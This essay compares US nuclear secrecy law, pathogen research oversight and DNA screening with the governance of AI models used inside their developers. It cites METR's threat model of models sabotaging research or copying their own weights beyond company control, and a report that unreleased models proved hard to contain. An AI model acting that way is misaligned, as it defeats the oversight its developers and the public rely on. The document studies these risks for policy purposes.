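# Nuclear Secrecy, Risky-Biology Review and DNA Screening as Precedents for Governing AI Inside Its Developers

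## Internal use of AI models and the objection to older precedents

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. Outsiders see little of this stage. Governments have longer experience with other hazards that begin in a laboratory. The United States has kept nuclear weapons information secret since the 1940s. More recently, it has reviewed life-science experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous and asked makers of synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. Several researchers treat this kind of experience as a precedent for AI. Others object that an AI model is information, so rules made for physical things such as reactors and viruses will fail for it.

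### What internal use is

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given enough computers. Customers who use a model through a website never receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's machines, which run the model and return an answer.

Internal use, which many authors call internal deployment, is the use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, before or without any release to outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) uses a wider definition that also includes released models when staff run them with extra abilities, broader access or weaker safety filters, so internal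 use can continue after release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows for models that stay inside the company for as long as they are used.

The models that staff use can differ considerably from those released to customers. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, even harmful ones, because they lack the training that teaches public models to refuse. Stix and colleagues also think it plausible that developers will let internal models read and change the company's code, use its computing clusters and help train their own successors. They admit that this is partly conjecture because the companies publish so little. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how regulators face the same lack of information. When a released model misbehaves, public scrutiny pushes the company to fix it, but the public doesn't see what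 happens in internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, likewise find outside oversight limited, although rules in California, New York and the European Union have begun to call for private periodic reports.

### Why the strongest models stay inside first

A developer has to run a model to test it, so some internal use comes before any release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* puts this period at weeks or months. Stix and colleagues collected the few cases on the public record. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as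 later models that staff apparently had before the public did.

Testing is only one reason to use a model internally before releasing it. Researchers' labour is the scarcest in an AI company, so a model that can do part of their work helps the company build the next model sooner. Selling access to that model brings in revenue, but it gives rivals the same help. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues therefore expected that a company near the front of the race might hold its best systems back. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that the company's Astra model had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that his team had moved some plans forward by six months. The newsletter article *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the remark beside OpenAI's figure that, by mid-August, its research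 staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' labour for every human workday. Sottiaux's remark is good evidence of the competitive motive, though a manager's social media post does not measure productivity.

By the end of 2026, fear of what release would do had given some staff another reason to keep models in-house. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and in internal tests the models have proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some staff think researchers can fix the problem, some would reserve future models for internal use, and others would stop training new ones.

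The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test results that a reader could check. Part of the story is public, however. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and Mills also traces the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. In the replies Mills reports, the companies don't dispute that the stronger models exist. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

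Withholding a model from the public may move the risk to a place where fewer people can see it, even though it looks cautious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) goes further. He wants the developer to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Both proposals restrict what a company does with its own product on its own premises, which is unusual for software regulation.

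### The argument from precedent

In January 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short argument that later authors have built on. The paper starts from ordinary product testing. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys happen before sale, which is early enough because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never buy or use it, and it can do so before anyone outside the company has access, so a test just before release comes too late. Before then, thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to machines outside the company's control.

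METR then says that society already requires people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results, and that it should require the same of developers whose models could automate AI research or help build biological weapons. METR makes this comparison in a single sentence and does not name the rules it has in mind.

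Stix and colleagues supply the rules. They looked at US regulation of biological agents, new chemicals, new pesticides, research reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices, and asked whether the government oversees a product while only its maker has it. They then concentrated on three fields in which an accident could be severe, fast, far-reaching and hard to undo:

- A laboratory that wants merely to possess certain agents, such as the Ebola virus, needs a certificate of registration from the US Department of Health and Human Services. It must submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and the Attorney General assesses it as a security risk.
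- A manufacturer that makes a new chemical in small quantities for research must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with it, its own employees included. To try the chemical on a test market it must satisfy the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and must state the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people exposed.
- A company that wants to test an unregistered pesticide needs an experimental use permit from the same agency, which looks at earlier results on toxicity and environmental harm.

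The study draws on these to propose risk assessments before internal use of an AI model, limits on which employees may use it and for what, disclosure of safety information to selected officials, and emergency plans. Acharya and Delaney argue similarly in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that AI companies should learn from the strict security practices of nuclear and biological research.

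Stix and colleagues deliberately picked cases in which regulators oversee a product before it reaches the market, so the three examples show that such oversight exists, but not that it is normal. They also show that companies cannot generally avoid regulation just because a product has not been released. A more serious difficulty is that all three examples concern substances. An official can ask how many kilograms of a chemical a company will make and how many people will breathe it, but it is not obvious what the maximum quantity would be for a file such as an AI model.

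### The objection

That difficulty is the seed of a broader objection. Its parts are scattered over a literature that mostly concerns nuclear weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Put together and aimed at internal use, they run as follows:

1. The older regimes control physical things.
2. An AI model is information, which people can copy at almost no cost.
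3. A model passes through no outside supplier who could refuse to provide it.
4. The danger of a model is hard to recognise in advance.
5. A model is general-purpose and commercially valuable.
6. A model can act by itself.

The objector therefore concludes that the older regimes are no guide to governing AI inside its developers. Premise 1 is about history and the rest are about AI, so they need different evidence.

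The best source for the historical claim is Vermeer (2024), *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND that compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer finds that effective regimes concentrate on physical assets. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, for instance, came to focus on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles because inspectors can monitor them, whereas secrets can't be recovered once they leak. Governments also control information through classification and intellectual property law, and Vermeer regards such tools as often necessary but not sufficient. He warns policymakers to distrust any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

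The difference from the older precedents that critics raise most often is that AI models can be copied cheaply. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a state helping another to build a nuclear programme has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, and that intelligence agencies notice. Once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the same contrast between fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, and models, which spread cheaply once their weights are released. Both passages describe what happens after a release. A developer that keeps its weights private still controls them, though one stolen copy would be enough to end that control.

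In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no input as "excludable" as those for nuclear weapons. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and the states that hold these can deny them to others. Horowitz and Kahn think advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them on machines from one Dutch company, but they argue that smugglers have moved many chips to China and that competitors will eventually make their own. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about chips, and call the dependence on finite physical inputs the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies. The critics therefore dispute whether AI has a durable chokepoint, a step that every user of a hazard must pass through and that few suppliers control. Their objection is stronger for internal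 use, because a developer that has already trained a model and has the machines to run it doesn't need to get the model from a supplier.

The fourth premise combines two doubts. The first is whether advanced AI as a class could cause a catastrophe at all. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, held that nobody had yet established a credible path to one, and that states act together only once they agree on a danger. Vermeer likewise found the AI scenarios less detailed and rigorous than those for nuclear war. Both wrote well before the incidents of 2026. The second doubt is whether anyone can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and later events have weakened it less. Bomb-makers must enrich uranium to a grade that civilian reactors do not need. Klyman and Piliero find no equivalent threshold in AI, where the system that helps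 a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Stix and colleagues add that developers may have to use an internal model to learn what it can do.

The more valuable a technology is, the more is lost by restricting it. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses across the economy and companies profit by spreading it widely. Vermeer cites encryption as a cautionary example. US export limits probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but determined users obtained it anyway, American software firms appear to have lost business to foreign ones, and the weakened "export-grade" standards left security holes that lasted for decades.

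The last premise, that a model may act by itself, comes mostly from people who want stricter control, including METR and Stix and colleagues. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) does not list it among the differences raised by critics of the nuclear comparison, which are generality, intangibility, the role of private actors, disagreement about risks, and fast, uncertain development. It still belongs in the objection, because a model might do harm even when only authorized people have access to it. A stolen bomb design does nothing until somebody builds the bomb, so a regime achieves most of its purpose by keeping designs away from the wrong people.

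Not all critics reject older precedents altogether. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the nuclear model in particular. So do Klyman and Piliero, who still want companies to carry out risk assessments like those for dangerous biological research. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works on the nuclear analogy, defends it as a way to find concepts, learn what will fail and imagine ambitious proposals, none of which requires the two technologies to be much alike. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it lends little support to METR's argument that society should require "the same" of AI developers, which assumes that the cases are alike in the ways that matter.

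### Information hazards and four points of control

If AI models are a problem because they are information, the closest precedents should be rules about dangerous information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from the dissemination, or potential dissemination, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An information-hazard regime is a set of rules on who may create, hold, pass on or use such information.

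Bostrom uses "data hazard" for the danger posed by specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, and "idea hazard" for the danger posed by a general idea alone. The idea of using fission for a bomb, for example, may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, and even a demonstration that it can be done helps imitators. He adds that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it learns that the secret is worth having.

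Model weights are most like a data hazard, because they are a long, exact file that would be useless in summary. The fit is imperfect, since weights are not true or false in the way a statement is, but a blueprint, too, is dangerous because it works. A company's training methods are closer to an idea hazard, since a few sentences might reveal them. Bostrom puts a model that acts by itself in a separate category, the artificial intelligence hazard, in which the threat comes from the program's cognitive sophistication and not from anything people learn from it.

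A government can step in at four points to control dangerous information: creation, holding, transfer and conversion. It can restrict the work that produces the information, set conditions for keeping it, restrict its transfer to other people, or wait until somebody turns it into a physical thing.

| Point of control | Nuclear weapon design | Dangerous pathogen | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Working out the design | Doing the experiment that yields the sequence or method | Training the model |
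| Holding | Keeping the documents | Keeping the data | Storing the weights |
| Transfer | Publishing the design or passing it on | Publishing the paper or sharing the sequence | Releasing the weights or giving outsiders access |
| Conversion | Building the device from fissile material | Making the DNA and growing the organism | Running the model on chips |

The bottom right-hand entry is the loosest fit, because a running model is a process rather than an object. It does, however, need physical chips and electricity.

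The points also differ in how reversible a mistake is, as METR observes of AI. A company that stops using a model internally ends the risks of that use, and one that withdraws a model from its customers ends the risk that they will misuse it. Stopping a training run after it has succeeded achieves much less, because the weights already exist and somebody may steal them. To use a model internally, a company must create, hold and run it, but need not transfer it to an outsider. A rule that applies only when information leaves the company will therefore miss internal use, unless it also counts disclosure to some of the company's own staff as a transfer.

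## How US law makes nuclear information secret from the start

US nuclear law counts disclosure to a company's own staff as a transfer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its successor of 1954 set up a category of information called Restricted Data, which nobody may receive without government approval, even employees of the company that holds it. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, no other US statute has established a programme to restrict the spread of information. The two Acts are therefore the most obvious counterexample to the claim that older regimes control only physical things.

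### Secrecy before the law

Physicists began keeping their nuclear research secret before any official asked them to. Experiments in Berlin in December 1938 showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus, and within months many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. From February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, tried to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their results. His first attempt failed, partly because he could not persuade the leading French group. But by June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing fission papers before publication and sending the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. Journals would eventually print these papers with their original dates, so the physicists kept credit for their discoveries.

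One of the withheld papers reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This is the clearest success for secrecy in the history Quist tells, but it came before any statute and depended on a German mistake that the paper could have corrected.

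The carbon measurement also shows why Congress later struggled to write a narrow law. It was basic physics, but it was also useful for building a reactor. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, left basic research free and restricted only "related technical information", but legislators could not find a workable way to separate the two. In early 1946, while they were still deliberating, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. This added to their worry that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak. The final atomic energy law, enacted on 1 August 1946, covered nearly all information about atomic energy.

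### What counts as Restricted Data

The 1954 Act, which is still in force, defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category. The 1946 definition was almost the same but did not mention weapon design. Both definitions cover much more than bombs, since the second part covers making bomb material and the third covers civilian power stations.

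Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has marked it as such, which is why lawyers and officials call it "born classified" or "born secret". The rule applies no matter who produces the information. A physicist with no government contract can create Restricted Data at home, and Quist points out that she might have no right to possess her own work, because she lacks a clearance. The Act allows her to work it out but forbids her to tell anyone whom the government has not authorised. The born-secret rule therefore leaves creation alone and concentrates on two of the four points of control, holding and transfer.

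Ordinary classification, unlike nuclear classification, rests on an executive order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) contains rules for both.

| | Restricted Data | Ordinary classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Executive order of the president |
| How secrecy begins | Automatically, once information fits the definition | An authorised official decides |
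| Whose information | Anyone's | Information that the government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it |
| How secrecy ends | Only by an official decision | By an official decision, or on a set date or event |

In practice the Energy Department, which inherited control of Restricted Data in 1977, treats "born secret" as a presumption. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". The director asks whether unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to national security, and considers whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help a hostile state or a terrorist, and how the public would benefit from it. If there is significant doubt, the director cannot classify the information. Detailed weapon designs are presumed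 secret, while basic science and most information about civilian reactors are presumed open. If the information comes from a private person with no government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify it, and they must do so in writing.

Quist objected to an earlier version of these rules, from 1998, arguing that if the Act itself makes information secret, officials can only declassify it, not classify it. He doubted that the Act allows the discretion the department has given itself. Whether or not he is right about the law, the practice is milder than the doctrine's name suggests. The remaining difference from ordinary classification is that a new weapons calculation is secret until an official acts, whereas an ordinary government memo starts out unclassified.

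### How information leaves the category

The U.S. Code instructs the government to keep Restricted Data under continuous review and identify any that it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test was stricter and allowed publication only if it would not adversely affect security. The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the nuclear programme, also had to approve all declassification. *Declassifying Classified Information*, a historical account, reports that relatively little was declassified under those terms. Congress relaxed the test in 1954 because it wanted American companies to build power reactors and because President Eisenhower had offered to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly nations.

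The Energy and Defense Departments may also jointly reclassify data as "Formerly Restricted Data" if they decide that it mainly concerns the military use of weapons. Despite the name, this data remains secret, but military personnel can see it with an ordinary military clearance. The departments may move weapon-design information back into the stricter Restricted Data category.

Restricted Data that leaks to a newspaper is still Restricted Data, and people with access to it must not confirm that it is secret or comment on its accuracy. The ban on comment guards against the clumsy suppression that Bostrom warned about. If a leak is authoritative enough, the department considers whether to declassify the information.

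### Clearances, guides, permits and penalties

A company that works with Restricted Data cannot decide on its own which employees get access to it. Under the U.S. Code, contractors and licensees must agree in writing not to give anyone access until the government has investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and found that access would not endanger security. If the investigation raises doubts about loyalty, the Federal Bureau of Investigation takes over. The 1954 Act led to two grades of clearance. A "Q" clearance allowed access to any classified data, and an "L" clearance allowed access only to Confidential data, the lowest level.

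A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but does not entitle her to see all of it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, insisted that workers receive only the information their jobs required, a rule known as need-to-know. Quist traces the rule to civilian scientists who managed weapons research from 1940, before the Army took charge, and wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Need-to-know limits how much one spy can take, but it also keeps useful and sometimes vital facts from honest workers. Quist reports a significant delay in at least one part of the project and an alleged near miss with an accidental chain reaction at the Oak Ridge uranium plant.

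Engineers cannot work out from a one-sentence definition which of their calculations are secret, so the department also has classification guides. Each guide lists specific pieces of information about a system or project and gives the level of secrecy for each. Trained staff use the guides to mark documents. The department must review its guides at least every five years. Even guides that are not themselves secret go only to people who need them, so outsiders cannot know exactly which information is secret.

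Civilian nuclear power strained this system because companies needed restricted information to design reactors. From 1951 the Commission allowed firms to join study teams, and 18 teams existed by December 1954. In April 1955 it began to issue access permits. The present rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976), allow US citizens and US companies to apply for data for use in their business, trade or profession. A corporate applicant gives its directors' names and citizenship, discloses any foreign control, and explains why it wants the data.

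The proof of need becomes stricter as the data become more sensitive. Applicants for most Confidential data need only show a potential use, but applicants for Secret data must describe specific projects. A firm that wants secret plutonium production data must already be making a substantial effort to develop or run a plant that requires it, or be serving a firm that is. For data on isotope separation, the process that enriches uranium, the main route to a permit requires applicants to have technical, managerial and financial capacity and to be free of foreign ownership or influence. Holders of that permit must send the department quarterly reports on technical information of interest to it, including their patent applications, which give the government a regular view of private research.

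No permit covers weapon design or Top Secret information. Even when a company has a permit, each employee needs a separate clearance to see the information it covers. The companion rules, which FindLaw reproduces, also require the company to determine that the employee's duties call for the access.

Some of these regulations may eventually lapse. In May 2026 the Energy Department issued a rule that would have put expiry dates on many of its regulations, but it withdrew the rule on 9 July after receiving adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). A parallel proposal was still open at the time. The regulations listed in the Federal Register's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) include those on nuclear classification and access permits. The Act would remain in force even if these regulations expired, and it had operated for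 half a century before the department first published classification rules in 1998.

The government can go to court before anyone has disclosed anything. The U.S. Code lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against a person who "is about to engage" in a violation. An injunction against a publisher is a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it occurs. The government has litigated against an uncooperative private party only once, in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned an article on the hydrogen bomb.

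Criminal penalties depend heavily on intent. Under the U.S. Code, a person who discloses or acquires Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison; until 1969 the law allowed the death penalty. Someone who discloses it without that intent, but with reason to believe it will be used for either purpose, faces up to ten years. Current and former officials, contractors, licensees and their employees also commit a much lighter offence if they knowingly disclose the data to an unauthorised person, whatever their intent. That offence carries a fine of up to $12,500 and no prison term. It does not cover an outsider who publishes his own calculations. Prosecutors would also struggle to convict him under the other provisions if he has no reason to expect harm, so an injunction is more useful against him.

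All these powers apply only to the nuclear field. Under the Act, the government can control information only where the Act itself or another law allows it, so the Energy Department could not declare a pathogen's genome or an AI model's weights born secret on its own authority.

### Soviet espionage and the 1949 test

In the best-known failure of nuclear secrecy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was closely modelled on the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

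Fuchs handed over the most valuable material before Congress created Restricted Data, so his case is poor evidence about automatic classification. It is better evidence about clearances and need-to-know, which the Act took over from the Manhattan Project, because he used his authorised access to get the material. Making information secret from the start does not stop an insider who already has it and is willing to break the law.

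Soviet scientists also learned from what the United States made public. *Declassifying Classified Information* observes that the United States disclosed a major secret at Hiroshima, because the explosion proved that a fission bomb would work. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard. Five days later the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the whole project, although its leaders knew that it would help other countries. They wanted citizens to be able to judge nuclear policy, and they expected that stating clearly what people could discuss would make the remaining secrets easier to keep. The Soviet programme still had to produce plutonium, but it had a stolen design, a published overview and proof that a bomb would work, so the 1949 test cannot show how much espionage contributed.

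### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, staff at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tested how much protection secrecy about bomb design still gave by examining whether a country with limited resources, the unknown "Nth" country to seek the bomb, could design one without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the documents the government has released so far.

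The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, such that a few of them would give a small nation real influence. They could use only open literature, along with unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression. All of them received Q clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be born secret even though every source was public.

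The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it sustains a chain reaction. A simpler uranium bomb would have taken less time, but they found implosion more interesting and thought it offered an Nth country more room for later development. They completed a first design by the end of 1965. The laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of the final version in April 1967, three years into the project and after about three person-years of work. Dobson later recalled that a senior weapons designer, James Frank, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

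In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, was sceptical that the design would have worked. Censors had removed the main conclusions from the laboratory's report, but the surviving fragments of its technical critique describe confidence in the predicted yield as unwarranted. He could find nobody in the report except the physicists themselves who expected the bomb to work as planned. He suspected a yield of a few kilotons at most, though he called this a hunch.

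The documents released since then somewhat support the laboratory's account. Frank told officials in briefings that the experiment was a success, and a State Department notice from the time describes the result as a workable design. But both are summaries, and the calculations behind them remain secret. It seems fair to conclude that three able physicists got most of the way to designing a fission bomb from public sources, and that nobody outside the government can check whether their design would have worked.

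Even if the experiment succeeded completely, its result would not extend to just any three physicists, because Frank said these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also drew on two decades of open publications about explosives, shock waves and reactors, which the designers of the first bomb did not have. The experiment therefore indicates how far secrecy had eroded by the mid-1960s, but provides little evidence of secrecy's value in 1945. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions. Frank added that stolen blueprints convey some basic facts, but that practical understanding is much harder to transfer.

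### Costs to science and later declassification

Scientists inside the nuclear programme warned early that secrecy could weaken the country. In November 1945 Groves asked a committee under the physical chemist Richard Tolman to recommend what the government should declassify. The committee accepted that close control of scientific information might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but said it "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years away. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission itself wrote that the country's main nuclear assets were the skills of its industry and scientists, many of whom worked outside the agency and needed free access to information.

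These are informed judgements, and nobody can measure the discoveries that secrecy prevented, but later disclosures show some of the harm. Between 1993 and 1997 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a full list of American nuclear tests with their yields, and figures for the country's stocks of highly enriched uranium and weapons-grade plutonium. She also opened most of the secret research on inertial confinement fusion, which compresses fuel to release energy and which civilian laser scientists had wanted to study freely. The release of so much information in so few years suggests that much of it had stayed secret longer than security required.

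O'Leary's programme matters to the dispute over how secrecy changes. In his history *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein describes secrecy as "sticky": critics who join the government tend to adapt to it. He also finds that officials have strengthened control by publishing some facts to defend the secrecy of others, as with the Smyth Report. A reviewer for the Federation of American Scientists, who watched O'Leary's reforms closely, counters that she dislodged secrecy repeatedly and that the choice of leader matters more than the wording of policy. The information she released stayed public because nobody could take it back, but both writers agree that her influence did not last, since later secretaries behaved more like her predecessors.

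### Why fissile material makes the record hard to judge

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today it has nine. It is hard to tell how much secrecy contributed to this, because a bomb needs fissile material as well as a design, and governments have controlled both. A country that never built a bomb may have lacked the knowledge, the material or the wish. Treaties and alliances also gave many countries reasons not to try.

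The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment assumed that their country could obtain plutonium, so they worked only on the bomb's design. They completed it on paper in three person-years. An appendix to the laboratory's report estimated that producing the plutonium would require a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, typically costing $60 million, and then about $10 million a year for several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium. Wellerstein also considers the paper design trivial compared with making the material and assembling the device, and the National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. By the 1960s, then, secrecy about the basic design of a fission bomb was probably doing much less to limit that spread than the difficulty of getting the material.

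Secrecy may nevertheless be part of the reason fissile material is hard to make. Restricted Data includes the methods for producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and the critical details of those processes still start out presumed secret. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody has run a version of Livermore's experiment in which a team tries to build a working enrichment plant from public sources.

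The 1946 Act was based on the assumption that helping a country build reactors would help it build bombs. The 1954 Act allowed such help and relied on safeguards to stop countries from diverting the material to weapons. Quist describes this as an implicit acceptance of the risk. Over the following decades, knowledge of reactors spread widely, but nuclear weapons spread slowly. This suggests that political restraint and controls on material could slow the spread of weapons even after much of the knowledge had become available, though the government never shared its weapon designs or its best enrichment methods as openly.

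## Private companies and a magazine under the Atomic Energy Act

In 1960 several American companies wanted to start work on the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Until then the government and its contractors had produced almost everything the Atomic Energy Act made secret, so officials had never had to decide what "born secret" meant for a firm using its own money and ideas. Over the next forty years the same question came up with laser fusion, a laser method of enriching uranium, and a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. These cases are the part of the nuclear record closest to the situation of a private AI company.

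Much of the evidence comes from *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), an inquiry by the House Committee on Government Operations. It includes a study by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, who worked from the Atomic Energy Commission's internal papers.

### The gas centrifuge

The Commission had known for years that private work might be a problem. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark advised it that Congress had apparently meant the 1946 Act to cover atomic research "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". He admitted that the Act would be difficult to apply to private activities, and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words. The Commission sent his letter to its oversight committee in Congress, but nothing came of it. The issue hardly arose during the 1950s, because a company that wanted restricted information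 had to sign a contract or access agreement that bound it to the Commission's secrecy rules.

A centrifuge company might not need to sign any agreement, because private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and an American firm could build on it. If the Commission shut American companies out, it would put them at a disadvantage just when the government wanted them to win the world market in nuclear technology. But centrifuge plants might be small, cheap and easy to hide. A contractor's report, which the National Security Archive published with its *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), judged that a small clandestine plant would in general not be too difficult to build. The Commission's chairman, John McCone, and Secretary of State Christian Herter also tried to persuade European allies to keep their own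 centrifuge research secret. According to the National Security Archive, McCone knew that this might fail but thought it "worth trying".

At home, the Commission's staff first proposed to treat centrifuges much like reactors. A company could have a permit for secret centrifuge data if it followed the security rules, gave the Commission all its technical results and let the government use its inventions in return for a royalty. The staff noticed that a company with no interest in the Commission's data would escape these terms, so they added a clause applying the rule "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". The rule took effect on 20 April 1961. Hewlett points out that the Commission was implying that private centrifuge research would inevitably produce born-secret information, and that this alone brought the company under the rule.

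By 1964 the Commission had less reason to accommodate the companies because its own contractors had moved well ahead of the modest private efforts. The staff proposed cutting private firms off from the government's centrifuge data but letting them continue with what they had, under a stricter rule. The staff also considered forbidding any private person to receive or pass on secret centrifuge information, which would have made it very hard to run a private project. They rejected this because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking people's property without due process and compensation, and officials did not want to test in court whether they could impose such a ban on a firm that had never used government data.

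### A rule for private secrets

The stricter rule was called Part 26, after its intended place in the federal regulations. Anyone who wanted to pass on Restricted Data from private work would have needed a permit, even if they had no connection to the government's programme. The Commission's staff had become uneasy in the autumn of 1963, when they saw companies developing devices for commercial purposes that would also be useful for making fissile material or weapons. Many of the engineers had earlier worked on secret Commission projects. Declassifying the devices would have been easiest, but the staff feared that this would encourage more people to take their ideas to private industry.

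The Commission approved a draft rule in March 1965, on condition that the staff ask the Justice Department whether it was legal. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the department, went through the Act section by section and doubted that it was. One section, for instance, let the Commission protect data that a person received in connection with an activity authorised under the Act, a description that hardly fits someone working alone. Barrett also thought that Congress would have mentioned a step as drastic as controlling private ideas if it had intended one. Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, conceded that this argument had "substantial merit", but replied that the Congress of 1946 had been preoccupied with protecting the secret of the bomb and that its Act should be read as a whole in that light. In 1966 Justice Department officials accepted the rule, provided that the Commission removed the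 references to criminal penalties.

Outside lawyers objected after the Commission published the draft in 1967. The New York City Bar Association replied that the rule's legal authority rested mainly on the definition of Restricted Data not expressly excluding private work. It called this "fragile support" for such a large restriction on private individuals, and also thought the rule unconstitutional. The American Civil Liberties Union called it a prior restraint. Parks and his colleagues tried to make the rule less vague by defining the secret categories more sharply, but other staff objected that sharp definitions left loopholes. The commissioners considered another version in January 1969, were still unconvinced, and sent the legal questions out for further study, but they never issued the rule.

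Anyone drafting a similar rule for another technology would face the same difficulty. Making information secret from birth is attractive because a broad definition covers discoveries that nobody has foreseen, but it also leaves private researchers unable to tell what they may say. The Commission spent five years looking for wording that would cover such discoveries and still make clear to researchers what they could say, but did not find it.

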